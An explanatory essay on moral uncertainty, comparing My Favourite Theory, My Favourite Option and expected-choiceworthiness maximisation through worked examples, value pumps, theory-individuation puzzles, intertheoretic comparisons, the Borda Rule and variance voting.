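# Should an AI follow its most credible moral theory or hedge between several?

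## Moral uncertainty and three rules for acting on it

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral theory is true, as opposed to uncertainty about the facts of a situation. For example, a person might give some credence to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is whichever produces the most well-being, and some to the view that killing an innocent person is wrong however much good it would do. Such views often agree in practice. When they disagree, a person, or an AI system that acts on moral considerations, has to choose without knowing which is correct. One way to choose is to follow the most credible theory and disregard the rest. The other is to hedge by letting less credible theories influence the choice too, for instance by picking an option that isn't terrible according to any of them.

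*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) begins with Alice, who has £20. She could eat out, or she could pay for four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. If she doubted whether the nets would work, her uncertainty would be factual, and a good study might remove it. But even if she knew exactly what the money would do, she might not know how much she owes to distant strangers, and so whether she is obliged to give it away. More evidence about the nets would not resolve this moral uncertainty.

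MacAskill and colleagues think almost everyone should be morally uncertain about contentious questions, because ethics is hard, people who have thought about it equally long disagree, and people are generally overconfident. In psychological research cited in their book, subjects who claimed to be 98% certain of something were wrong about 30% of the time. The argument from overconfidence is indirect, since nobody can check moral beliefs against known answers.

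### Credence and choiceworthiness

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A person's credences in rival theories sum to 1. MacAskill and colleagues leave open whether the credences that matter are those a person actually has or those they ought to have. They also do not assume that anyone's credences are as exact as the decimals in the examples.

Choiceworthiness is how strongly a moral theory favours an option. An option is permissible on a theory if no available alternative is more choiceworthy on that theory; otherwise it is wrong. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson calls choiceworthiness "moral value".

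Moral theories differ in how much structure they give to choiceworthiness. An ordinal theory only ranks the options, so the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent it as well as 100, 2 and 1 do. An interval-scale theory also fixes how the differences compare, for example that the gap between the best option and the second is twice the gap between the second and the third. Its zero point and unit size are still conventional, as they are for temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit, so multiplying all its numbers by the same positive constant, or adding the same constant to each, leaves the theory unchanged. Some moral codes lack even a ranking. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, gives the example of the Ten Commandments, which neither assign scores to acts, such as 10 for remembering the Sabbath and −50 for coveting, nor order acts by how well they satisfy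 the list.

### Which "should"?

It is not obvious what question a rule for moral uncertainty answers, because "should" has more than one sense. If utilitarianism is true, then in one sense a person should do what utilitarianism requires, whatever that person believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates a second sense with a case by Frank Jackson. A doctor can treat a minor skin complaint with drug A, which will very likely relieve it without curing it, or with drug B or C. One of B and C is a complete cure and the other is fatal, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. The doctor should prescribe the cure in the first sense but drug A in the second, even though the doctor knows A is not the best treatment.

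MacAskill and colleagues construct a moral counterpart. Susan has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, Anne, who is human, and Charlotte, who is a chimpanzee. If Anne gets all of it, she survives with a welfare of 50. If Charlotte gets all of it, she recovers fully, with a welfare of 100. If they share it, each survives with a welfare of 49. Susan is sure that she ought to maximize total welfare, but she has a credence of 0.5 that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing and 0.5 that it counts as much as human welfare. On the first view, the totals are 50 for treating Anne, 49 for sharing and 0 for treating Charlotte; on the second, they are 50, 98 and 100. Susan therefore knows that sharing is wrong whichever view is true. Yet sharing seems to be the only responsible choice, because it falls at most 2 units short of the best total, while treating only one patient risks falling 50 short.

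If "should" had only one meaning, Susan's conclusion that she should share the drug would contradict both of the theories she takes seriously. MacAskill and colleagues therefore use a separate word, "appropriate". One option is more appropriate than another if a rational and morally conscientious agent with the same options and beliefs would prefer it. A conscientious agent tries to find out what is right, prefers doing right to doing wrong, and minds serious wrongs more than slight ones. Gustafsson and his co-author Olle Torpman use nearly the same standard, which is what a morally conscientious person would choose. In their 2020 book, MacAskill and colleagues deliberately leave open whether such a standard belongs to morality, at a second level, or to rationality.

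Some philosophers deny that there is any such standard. On their view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses under the name "externalism", what people should do depends on the true moral principles and on their beliefs about ordinary facts, but not on their moral beliefs. Weatherson (2002), in the review *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences, by Ted Lockhart*, supports this with the story of Jane. She is on her way to visit a sick friend in hospital when a stranger on the subway convinces her that morality demands impartial concern for everyone. She now believes that she ought to visit whichever patient most needs a visitor, but she sees her friend anyway, feeling a little guilty. If the stranger was wrong, Jane did the right thing out of care for her friend, and Weatherson finds nothing to criticise in the act. On this view, a desire to do the right thing, whatever it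 turns out to be, is a kind of fetish, and Jane is no worse for lacking it. Elizabeth Harman worries instead that if moral beliefs settled what people should do, false moral beliefs would excuse terrible acts.

*Moral Uncertainty* replies that a person can care both about their friends and about acting rightly, and that someone without the second concern would have no motive to change a habit they came to see as wrong. Susan has an excuse because she has done her best to find out what is right; certainty alone does not provide one. This seems a fair answer to the charge of fetishism. Jane's story is also weaker than it looks, because it stipulates that the stranger was wrong, which Jane had no way of knowing. This does not show that externalism is false, but it does show why so many people want something more, since "follow the true theory" is no use to someone who does not know which theory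 is true. The dispute between the rules below is among those people.

### The rules and where they came from

Catholic theologians argued over a version of the problem in the seventeenth century. The Jansenists held that one must avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong. Some Jesuits held the more permissive view that one may perform an act if the principle allowing it is at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. Philosophers returned to the question in the late twentieth century, often using abortion as the example.

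Edward Gracely, in *On the Noncomparability of Judgments Made by Different Ethical Theories* (1996), considered an act that the most plausible ethical system modestly supports and a less plausible system strongly condemns. Should the agent be cautious, because the condemnation is so strong? Gracely thought not. Ethical systems see the moral world in such different ways, he argued, that comparing the strength of support in one with the strength of opposition in another is "intrinsically invalid", and the agent should act on the most defensible system. Lockhart (2000), in the book that Weatherson reviewed, gave this position the name My Favourite Theory, which was not meant kindly. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, states it in a form that comes to this:

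Under *My Favourite Theory*, an option is acceptable if and only if the theory in which the agent has the most credence permits it. If several theories tie for the most credence, permission from any one of them is enough.

Gustafsson and Torpman's 2014 defence of the rule added clauses for ties. These clauses make no difference when one theory is clearly the most credible and permits only one option.

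Lockhart preferred to start from the options, and the main principle of his 2000 book is to do what one is most confident is permissible. In Weatherson's example, a person who is fairly confident that eating sirloin is permissible, but certain that eating tofu is, should eat the tofu under this principle. Gustafsson and Torpman later called this kind of rule My Favourite Option.

Under *My Favourite Option*, an option is acceptable if and only if no alternative is more likely to be permissible. The likelihood that an option is permissible is the sum of the agent's credences in the theories that permit it.

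The two rules can easily lead to different choices when there are more than two theories. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least.

| Kira's view | Credence | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare counts | 0.4 | Pork pie |
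| Vertebrate welfare counts, clams' is negligible | 0.3 | Linguine |
| All animal welfare counts | 0.1 | Curry |
| Eating pork is always wrong | 0.2 | Linguine or curry |

Her favourite theory is the first, so under My Favourite Theory she orders the pie. The pie has a 0.4 chance of being permissible, the linguine 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, and the curry 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. Under My Favourite Option she orders the linguine, the dish most likely to be permissible.

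Neither rule makes any use of how wrong an option is. Lockhart saw this as a limitation, and proposed that where rightness comes in degrees one should maximise its expected amount. That is in substance the third rule, which MacAskill and colleagues defend for cases where the agent can work out the expectation:

*Maximising expected choiceworthiness.* An option is acceptable if and only if no alternative has a higher credence-weighted average of choiceworthiness.

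With credences p₁ to pₙ in theories T₁ to Tₙ, and cᵢ(A) for the choiceworthiness of option A on theory Tᵢ, the average is

EC(A) = p₁c₁(A) + p₂c₂(A) + … + pₙcₙ(A).

For Susan, sharing the drug scores 73.5, while treating Anne and treating Charlotte each score 50, so she shares it. She could not do so under My Favourite Theory or My Favourite Option, because no theory she has any credence in permits sharing. Kira's case has no numbers, but Newberry and Ord think it plausible that she would choose the curry, because little more than her own enjoyment is at stake on the human-centred view, and much more is at stake on the views that condemn the pie or the clams.

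The main positive argument for the third rule is that it treats moral uncertainty like any other kind. Expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under uncertainty, weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability, and it is hard to see why moral propositions should be an exception. Moral truths may hold necessarily, but people can be uncertain about necessary truths, including those of mathematics, and still use probabilities to make decisions. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a bet that pays $1 if the 1000th decimal digit of π is a 7. Someone who has not worked out the digit should pay up to 10 cents for the bet, although the answer could not have been different.

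They also describe Sophie, who is unsure whether chickens are persons and cannot tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what it takes to be a person. If factual and moral doubt called for different treatment, she might have to find out which kind hers was before deciding whether to eat chicken, which would be very odd. The argument supports hedging in general, but it establishes the averaging formula only if the theories supply numbers that can meaningfully be averaged.

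Most writers on the subject since Lockhart have favoured some version of the third rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Lockhart, Jacob Ross, Andrew Sepielli, and MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (*Moral Uncertainty*) among its defenders. It names only Gracely, Gustafsson and Torpman as defenders of My Favourite Theory, and Gustafsson gave the rule up in 2022.

### One choice under all three rules

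A small case from Gustafsson shows the disagreement. An agent can go up or down and has credence in two moral theories, here 0.6 in T1 and 0.4 in T2. Going up is worth 5 on T1 and 1 on T2. Going down is worth 4 on both.

| Option | Value on T1 (credence 0.6) | Value on T2 (credence 0.4) | Chance of being permissible | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 5 | 1 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| Down | 4 | 4 | 0.4 | 4.0 |

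An agent who follows My Favourite Theory goes up, because T1 is the favourite theory and up is better on T1. An agent who follows My Favourite Option also goes up, because up has a 0.6 chance of being right and down only 0.4. An agent who follows the third rule goes down, because the weighted sums are 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 for up and 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 4 = 4 for down. Compared with going down, going up gains one unit if T1 is true and loses three if T2 is true, so the third rule would favour up only if the agent's credence in T1 exceeded 0.75.

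Makins gives a more realistic case with the same structure. A lottery winner can give the money to close relatives or to a malaria charity. She has a credence of 0.6 in a view on which giving to the relatives is slightly better (60 against 40), and 0.4 in an impartial view on which giving to the charity is far better (1000 against 10). The expected choiceworthiness is 424 for the charity and 40 for the relatives, but the first two rules favour the relatives.

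Both calculations treat one unit on T1 as worth the same as one unit on T2, but nothing in the description of the theories guarantees this. An interval-scale theory stays the same when all its numbers are multiplied by a positive constant, so T1's values could also be written as 50 for up and 40 for down. The expected choiceworthiness is then 30.4 for up and 25.6 for down, and the third rule selects up. Doubling T1's original numbers instead produces a tie, at 6.4 each. Adding a constant to them doesn't affect the comparison, since both options gain equally. Rescaling a theory never changes which option is best on it, so it doesn't change the answer given by either of the first two rules.

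So the complaint that My Favourite Theory ignores the higher stakes on T2 depends on the claim that the stakes on T2 are higher. Gustafsson replies that if this claim makes no sense, the complaint "can't get off the ground". MacAskill and colleagues hold that such claims often make sense, and that where they do not, there is still a principled way to put the theories on one scale. Much of the dispute over hedging depends on which side is right.

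## What it takes to follow one theory consistently

A rule for moral uncertainty has to work over a series of choices as well as in a single one. The main positive argument of Gustafsson and Torpman's *In Defence of My Favourite Theory* (2014) is that an agent who follows one theory will choose consistently over time, without comparing theories. My Favourite Option also requires no such comparisons, but it can lead an agent to choose B over A, C over B, and then A over C.

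### The value pump

A value pump is a series of choices, each approved by the agent's decision rule, that leads to a worse outcome than one the agent passed up, according to every theory it has credence in. It is modelled on the money pump, in which a trader with circular preferences pays a little for each of several swaps and ends up with the original goods and less money.

The pump against My Favourite Option needs three theories with a credence of 1/3 each and three options that the theories rank in rotation.

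| Theory | Credence | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | 1/3 | A, B, C |
| T2 | 1/3 | B, C, A |
| T3 | 1/3 | C, A, B |

There is also an option A−, which is slightly worse than A on all three theories and ranks immediately below it on each. Suppose the agent has A and can swap it for C. T2 and T3 rank C above A, so swapping has a 2/3 chance of being right, and the agent swaps. It then swaps C for B, which T1 and T2 rank higher. Finally, it swaps B for A−, which T1 and T3 rank higher. The agent started with A and now has A−, which is worse whichever theory is true.

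An agent who looked ahead would avoid ending up with A− in this series. Knowing that B would lead to A−, it would stop at C, which is better than A− on two theories out of three. But if the same options come in a different order, even an agent with foresight ends up with A−. Suppose it chooses first between taking A− and going on, then between taking B and going on, and finally between A and C. At the last step it would choose C over A. At the second step, going on therefore means getting C, so it would take B, which beats C. At the first step, going on means getting B, so it takes A−, which beats B, although it could have had A by going on twice and then choosing A.

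MacAskill and colleagues doubt that value pumps prove much and cite Arif Ahmed's proposal that agents with circular preferences can regulate their choices to avoid exploitation. Gustafsson replies that a very minimal form of backward reasoning is enough to rebut Ahmed.

My Favourite Theory does better here. If the agent has slightly more credence in T1 than in the others, it follows T1 at every step, and since T1 ranks A above C, it refuses the first swap. More generally, as long as its credences stay fixed, the agent chooses as if it were certain of its favourite theory. It can go round in circles only if that theory does, and then, Gustafsson argues, the theory is to blame and not the rule. (The cases that later turned him against the rule are ones in which credences change between choices.)

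Maximising expected choiceworthiness also avoids this pump. If the agent keeps the theories on the same scale throughout, the rule gives each option a single number, and ranking options by number cannot produce a cycle. The pump therefore supports My Favourite Theory only against other rules that avoid comparisons between theories.

### Repairing the rule

Gustafsson and Torpman's rule went through four versions. The first did not cover ties between theories. The second, which is the version stated earlier, allows an act if any of the tied theories allows it.

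That creates a new difficulty, which Gustafsson and Torpman illustrate with a mink farm and MacAskill and colleagues with abortion clinics. In the clinic example, John divides his credence equally between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view. He may sabotage a clinic on Wednesday because the pro-life view permits it, and then punish himself for the sabotage on Thursday because the pro-choice view permits that.

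The third version therefore disregards a tied theory if the agent has violated it more recently than the others. John violated the pro-choice view on Wednesday, so on Thursday only the pro-life view counts, and he may not punish himself. He must follow the pro-life view as long as the tie lasts. He obeyed that view first by accident, but he no longer acts against himself.

With more than two tied theories, whether this clause stops the value pump depends on how one reads it. In the pump, swapping A for C violates T1, and swapping C for B violates T3. If the clause excluded only the theory violated last, T3, then T1 could still permit the final swap to A−, and the pump would work against My Favourite Theory too. On a stricter reading, the clause excludes any theory that the agent has violated more recently than some other tied theory. That leaves only T2, which the agent has never violated.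 T2 ranks B above A−, so the agent keeps B. If an agent starts without having violated any of the tied theories and follows the stricter reading, at least one of them always permits every choice it has made, so it cannot end up worse off on all of them.

The other repair concerns dominance, the principle that an agent should prefer one option to another if it is better on some theories the agent has credence in and equally good on all the rest. Suppose a theory with 60% of the agent's credence permits both A and B, while a theory with the other 40% permits A and forbids B. The first three versions allow either option. But A is certain to be permissible and B might be wrong, so the agent has no reason to take the risk. The fourth version uses less credible theories to break such ties.

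Under the final rule, the agent chooses an option that its most credible theory permits. If several theories tie for most credible, it keeps only those it has gone longest without violating and chooses an option that one of them permits. If more than one option qualifies, the agent uses the next most credible theory to choose among them, and so on down the list.

MacAskill and colleagues, whose unpublished criticisms prompted these changes, accept that the changes work. They regard the two problems as fixable flaws, although the fixes remove the simplicity that was much of the rule's appeal. Their main objection is to something all four versions share.

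### What counts as one theory?

Every version depends on which theory is the most credible, which depends on how the agent divides moral views into theories. In a case from the book, Sophie can kill one person to save ten. She has 60% credence in utilitarianism, which requires the killing, and 40% in a non-consequentialist theory, which forbids it. Under My Favourite Theory, she must kill. Then she learns that what she took for one theory is really two slightly different forms of utilitarianism, and she gives each 30%. Both require the killing, so her total credence that killing is right is still 60%. But the non-consequentialist theory is now the one she finds most credible, so she must not kill.

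My Favourite Option gives the same answer however finely one divides theories, because it adds up credence across them. To make their own rule equally determinate, Gustafsson and Torpman need a test for when two versions of a moral view count as one theory. They propose that two versions are the same theory if and only if the agent is certain never to face a situation in which they give different prescriptions.

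This gives Sophie an answer. If she is certain that the two forms of utilitarianism will never disagree in any choice she faces, they count as one theory with 60% of her credence, and she kills. If she thinks there is any chance they will disagree, they count as two, and she refrains. It is strange that a remote possibility of disagreement in some later choice should settle whether she kills someone today, but the result is no longer arbitrary.

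A more serious problem is that hardly anyone could be certain of such a thing. Moral views leave many questions open. A person who accepts ordinary morality may not know how much more they owe to their own children than to strangers, or how bad it is to break a promise, and every possible answer could affect some future choice. Each combination of answers is then a separate theory, in which the person has very little credence.

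MacAskill and colleagues turn this into a counterexample. Tracy must choose between a larger total benefit distributed unequally and a slightly smaller one distributed equally. She is almost certain of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. She doesn't know exactly how much more they matter, and the possible weightings would lead to different choices in a few rare cases, though not in this one.

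| Theory | Tracy's credence | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 2% | The larger, unequal benefit |
| 98 versions of prioritarianism | 1% each | The smaller, equal benefit |

Her favourite theory is utilitarianism. Under Gustafsson and Torpman's rule she must choose the unequal distribution, although she is 98% sure that doing so is wrong. They can't defend this by claiming that more is at stake for utilitarianism, because they think comparing stakes between theories makes no sense.

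### Is the objection a value pump in disguise?

Gustafsson and Torpman anticipated cases of this sort and discussed an agent who spreads credence over 100 versions of Kantianism. Their reply is a dilemma, which Gustafsson restates for Tracy's case. It may seem wrong for her to follow utilitarianism because the equal distribution is far more likely to be right. But that is the reasoning behind My Favourite Option, and it leads to the value pump. Or it may seem wrong because the 98 versions of prioritarianism belong together as a single theory. In that case there is a non-arbitrary way of grouping theories, and My Favourite Theory can adopt it. Tracy's favourite theory would then be prioritarianism, with 98% of her credence, and she would choose the equal distribution.

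In unpublished work, Gustafsson attributed to his critics the principle that a conscientious person will not do what is almost certainly wrong when an alternative is almost certainly right. MacAskill and colleagues deny relying on this principle, and they are right that it is inconsistent with maximising expected choiceworthiness. On their view, someone who is 98% sure that an act is slightly wrong should still perform it if the other 2% of their credence is in a theory on which refusing would be a catastrophe.

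In 2022 Gustafsson considered a more modest principle, that a theory with minuscule credence should not decide what the agent does. He argues that this is a weaker form of My Favourite Option and leads to the same circles, just as supermajority voting leads to the same paradoxes as simple majority voting, only less often.

A circle is easy to build at Tracy's own level of confidence. One example has fifty theories, each with a credence of 2%, and fifty options, numbered 1 to 50. The first theory ranks the options in numerical order, with option 1 best. The second starts with option 2 and puts option 1 last, the third starts with option 3 and ends with 1 and then 2, and so on. Option 1 then beats option 2 on every theory except the second, option 2 beats option 3 on every theory except the third, and option 50 beats option 1 on every theory except the first. An agent who starts with option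 1 can swap it for 50, then 49, and so on down to 2, and finally swap 2 for a slightly worse version of option 1, while being 98% sure at each of the fifty swaps that it is doing the right thing.

So a rule against defying near-certainty can fail in some series of choices. But this does little to defend Tracy's choice, because the circle requires fifty options and fifty theories that rank them in perfect rotation, while Tracy's problem arises with only two options and a familiar moral view with one number left open.

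Gustafsson's rule favours theories like utilitarianism, which have no arbitrary number to fill in, over theories like prioritarianism, which have one. He also suggests that this bias may be justified, because arbitrariness is a defect in a moral theory. Arbitrariness may well be a defect, but Tracy has presumably taken it into account already. If she is still 98% confident in prioritarianism after considering the arbitrariness of its weighting, a rule that penalises the theory for it counts the same defect twice.

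### Following a family of theories

The other half of the dilemma is more promising for My Favourite Theory. If the versions of prioritarianism belong together, we could follow the group. But its members sometimes disagree. When 60 of Tracy's 98 versions favour one option and 38 favour another, we can't follow prioritarianism without a way to decide what the group as a whole recommends.

Christian Tarsney gave an answer in 2017, called Coarse-Grained My Favourite Theory, and Gustafsson later suggested a rule of this kind in his own defence of My Favourite Theory. The agent first groups together theories whose choiceworthiness it can compare. It then takes the class in which it has the most credence, chooses the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness by the theories in that class, and ignores the other classes. If Sophie can compare her two forms of utilitarianism, they form a class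 in which she has 60% credence, and learning about the distinction between them no longer reverses her choice. If Tracy can compare the versions of prioritarianism with one another, but not with utilitarianism, they form a class in which she has 98% credence.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that the problem returns if none of Tracy's theories are comparable with each other, because each theory is then its own class and the 2% theory wins again. This is a strong assumption, since theories that differ only in one weighting seem among the easiest to compare. If any theories can be compared, the coarse-grained rule probably gets Tracy's case right.

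The coarse-grained rule does so, however, by relying on comparisons between theories, which the original rule was meant to avoid. The more theories can be compared, the more the agent hedges. If all theories are comparable, there is only one class, and the rule is the same as maximising expected choiceworthiness. If none are, it is the same as the fine-grained rule, and Tracy follows the theory with 2% credence.

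### Which problem is harder?

My Favourite Option also has an individuation problem, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that its verdicts depend on how one divides up the options. Suppose an agent is 60% confident that it should give a sum of money away and 40% confident that it should keep the money for its family. Giving is the favourite option. But if there are two charities, and the theories that require giving are evenly split over which one deserves the money, each donation has only a 30% chance of being right, so keeping the money becomes the favourite option at 40%. The Encyclopedia also considers the circles in My Favourite Option "an even worse form of sequential failure" than the one that led Gustafsson to abandon My Favourite Theory, because the agent is certain to end up worse off, not just in expectation.

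If these were the only two rules that work without comparisons, My Favourite Theory might still be the better choice. MacAskill and colleagues argue that both rules leave out information available even when theories only rank the options. In one example, Julia, a judge, is very confident that a defendant is innocent, but if she acquits him, a crowd will riot and people will die.

| Theory | Julia's credence | Ranking, best first |
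|---|---|---|
| A variant of utilitarianism | 35% | Convict, retry, acquit |
| A variant of common-sense morality | 34% | Retry, acquit, convict |
| A deontological theory | 31% | Acquit, retry, convict |

Under both favourite rules Julia convicts, although theories with 65% of her credence rank conviction last. Every theory ranks a retrial first or second. For such cases, MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda Rule, from voting theory. An option gets one point for each alternative that a theory ranks below it, and the agent weights those points by her credence in the theory. Conviction scores 2 × 0.35 = 0.70, acquittal 0.34 + 2 × 0.31 = 0.96, and a retrial 0.35 + 2 × 0.34 + 0.31 = 1.34. Under this rule, which uses only the theories' rankings, Julia orders a retrial.

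The Borda Rule has its own problems. Between two options, it picks the one with more credence behind it, so an agent following it would make every swap in the original value pump. Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change the result. If a theory with 60% credence ranks A above B and a theory with 40% credence ranks B above A, then A wins. If a slightly worse version of B is added, which both theories rank just below B, A scores 1.2 and B scores 1.4, so B wins. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is sensitive to how one divides up the options. They also accept that their account can produce circular preferences across different choices, and they treat whether an agent should plan ahead to avoid the consequences as a separate question.

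Even so, My Favourite Theory has the harder problem. Its rivals lead to cyclical choices only when the agent's credences have a special pattern and the agent faces particular choices in a particular order. Fragmentation affects almost anyone whose preferred moral view is imprecise, and they can end up making an everyday decision by a theory they almost entirely reject. The best available remedy is to follow a family of theories, which requires comparing choiceworthiness between theories within the family. Defenders who accept that remedy can no longer object to all comparisons between theories, and need to explain why comparisons between families are impossible.

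## Whether the stakes can be compared across theories

The usual objection to My Favourite Theory is that it ignores how much is at stake. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this with an agent whose credence is almost evenly split.

| Option | T1 (credence 51%) | T2 (credence 49%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Permissible | Gravely wrong |
| B | Slightly wrong | Permissible |

Suppose that according to T1 there is no moral difference between harming people and failing to prevent harm, while according to T2 the difference is very important. An agent can either seriously harm many people to prevent a slightly greater harm to others (option A) or leave things as they are (option B). Under My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option, the agent chooses A, which has a 51% chance of being right. That seems reckless, because choosing B would avoid any risk of a grave wrong and make the agent only two percentage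 points more likely to do something wrong.

Jacob Ross described moral uncertainty as the problem of deciding which theory to accept. But if accepting a theory means doing what it ranks best, Susan should not accept either of hers, because her best choice is to share the drug between her two patients, which neither theory ranks best.

Gustafsson and Torpman reply that any such comparison of stakes is arbitrary. Gustafsson likens the units of different theories to national currencies, which have exchange rates even though there is no world currency. But he thinks any exchange rate between moral theories would be arbitrary.

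This reply works better against the table than against Susan's case. The table's argument depends entirely on the words "slightly" and "gravely", while Susan's case barely depends on the exchange rate between theories. Suppose one unit of choiceworthiness on the view that counts chimpanzees is worth k units on the view that doesn't. Sharing then has the highest expected choiceworthiness for every k between 1/48 and 24.5, because each theory ranks it only a little below its best option. A sceptic who rejects the hedge has to deny that even a very rough comparison is possible.

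### Three ways to set an exchange rate

Gustafsson and Torpman consider three methods of comparing stakes across theories and reject them all. MacAskill and colleagues think the stakes can be compared, but they also reject all three methods as accounts of how theories really compare.

Lockhart proposed treating each theory's best available option as equally good, and each theory's worst as equally bad. In any given choice, this makes the stakes the same for every theory, except those that are indifferent between all the options. It also changes the exchange rate between theories whenever the options change. And as Andrew Sepielli objected, there seems to be no reason to match the best and worst options rather than, say, the best and the average.

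Sepielli suggested that two moral differences are equally large if the agent would be equally disposed to blame someone over each, supposing the relevant theory were true. But a person's readiness to blame depends on temperament. Someone depressed to learn that a very demanding theory was true might blame people less, even though their wrongs would be no smaller. Asking how much we ought to blame doesn't help either, since for a utilitarian that depends on whether blaming does any good. We could ask instead how much blame would be fitting, but then we would need to explain where the numbers for fitting blame come from.

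The third method, which Ross and Sepielli both suggested, is to match two theories' units at a pair of options they agree about. For example, utilitarianism and prioritarianism agree that saving two people in identical circumstances is twice as good as saving one. If the prioritarian theory values a life at the square root of its years, giving nine more years to someone aged 16 is worth 25 − 16 = 9 on utilitarianism and 5 − 4 = 1 on prioritarianism, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian units. Giving nine more years to someone aged 64 is also worth 9 on utilitarianism but only about 0.54 on prioritarianism, which makes one prioritarian unit equal to about 16.5 utilitarian units, so the method gives two different rates for the same pair of theories.

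Gustafsson and Torpman found a contradiction that appears once there are three theories. Suppose each theory values two of three goods, as follows.

| Theory | Value of some pleasure | Value of some knowledge | Value of some beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| T2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| T3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The sizes of the three theories' units are u₁, u₂ and u₃. T1 and T3 both value pleasure, and if it is worth the same on both, then u₃ = 2u₁. Matching T1 and T2 on knowledge gives u₁ = 2u₂, and matching T2 and T3 on beauty gives u₂ = 2u₃. Together, these equations give u₃ = 2u₁ = 4u₂ = 8u₃, which is only possible if every unit is zero.

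The contradiction shows that we can't accept all three matches, but not which to reject. Christian Tarsney, who defends a version of the common-ground method, holds that a good has the same value on two theories unless the agent has some belief that explains the difference. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this assumes the agent already has beliefs about how theories compare, which a sceptic denies.

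### Comparisons that seem to make sense

These general methods fail, but particular comparisons may still make sense. For example, suppose two forms of utilitarianism differ only over whether animals count. It is natural to say that human lives have the same value on both, and that the theory that counts animals adds their value to that of humans.

Methods that match only the overall shape of theories can't capture this. In an example from the book, a world with 100 people and 800 animals is worth 100 on the humans-only theory and 500 on a theory that also counts animals. A world with the same 100 people and no animals is worth 100 on both. If we shrink the second theory's scale so that its best world also scores 100, the world without animals falls to 20. Someone who came to believe that animals matter would have to conclude that people matter a fifth as much as before.

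People also compare moral views in everyday speech. They might say that Laura used to think stealing from big corporations was only mildly wrong, and now finds it outrageous. A sceptic can reply that Laura has merely moved theft up her list of wrongs. That reading seems possible, but the judgment about the two forms of utilitarianism is harder to explain away.

MacAskill and colleagues propose a universal scale, modelled on mass, to explain how comparisons across theories could be true. Two physical theories can disagree about an object's mass because both are about the same quantity. They suggest that moral theories are likewise about one quantity, choiceworthiness, and that an option has a definite amount of it if a given theory is true.

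Even with such a scale, it can be hard to know where to place a theory on it. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being, and average utilitarianism ranks them by the amount per person. If one unit of total well-being counts the same as one unit of average well-being, the total view almost always determines the choice. Brian Hedden considers a policy that would raise the population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. An agent who maximised expected choiceworthiness on this scale would adopt the policy unless it was more than 99.9999999916% confident in the average view. If we instead scale the theories so that their stakes are equal for a population of 10¹⁰⁰, the average view determines nearly every real decision.

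MacAskill and colleagues don't think it counts against a comparison between theories if an improbable theory dominates as a result. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Nobody would have argued that destroying the planet must be less bad than it seemed because a small chance of it dominated the calculation. This is a good answer when we have independent reason to think the stakes are high, but it doesn't settle the population size at which to match the average and total views.

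### Variance voting

For theories that really are incomparable, MacAskill and colleagues recommend variance voting. The agent rescales each theory so that its scores have the same variance, which is the average squared distance from their mean. It then chooses the option with the highest average score, weighted by its credence in each theory. The rescaling is meant to give equally credible theories equal influence, not to discover how their stakes compare.

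Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories. The first scores options A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0, and the second scores them at 0, 90 and 100. Without any adjustment, the averages are 5, 49.5 and 50, so the agent chooses C. Dividing the second theory's scores by 10 equalises the variances and changes the averages to 5, 9 and 5. The agent then chooses B, which is nearly the best option on both theories. The Borda Rule would produce a three-way tie because it uses only the rankings.

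In this example, matching the best and worst options would have had the same effect. The methods give different results when one theory puts most options at its extremes. Suppose Sophie has 1% credence in an absolute prohibition on lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is 10 billion people living in agony. If we match the best and worst of all possible options, a lie on the first theory is as bad as that outcome on the second. Sophie would then not be allowed to lie to a murderer to save her family. Equalising the variances reduces the absolutist theory's influence, because its scores are so spread out.

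A geometrical argument also supports choosing variance. A theory that scores every option equally has no influence on a choice. If we treat each theory's scores as the coordinates of a point, the distance from that point to the nearest such indifferent theory is proportional to the standard deviation of the scores, so theories equally far from indifference have equal variance.

Variance can be measured over all possible options or only the available ones. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer the available ones, partly because nobody could survey all possible options. But then variance voting can't capture their original objection. When there are only two options, equalising the variances makes the gap between them the same size on every theory, so if just two theories disagree, the more credible one always wins. In the 51% table, the agent would choose A, the supposedly reckless option.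 Variance voting therefore supports hedging when a compromise option is available, as in Susan's case, but the argument from unequal stakes still depends on a real comparison of stakes across theories.

### Does moral uncertainty work like factual uncertainty?

The case for maximising expected choiceworthiness also rests on the analogy with factual uncertainty. The bet on a digit of π and Sophie's doubt about whether chickens are persons were meant to support that analogy, but in both examples the stakes share a single scale. The bettor counts winnings in dollars whatever the digit is. Sophie has a single scale too if she is certain how wrong it is to eat a person and unsure only whether a chicken is one. An agent torn between Kantianism and utilitarianism has no such scale. The analogy supports weighting values by credence, but the agent still needs values from both theories on a common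 scale.

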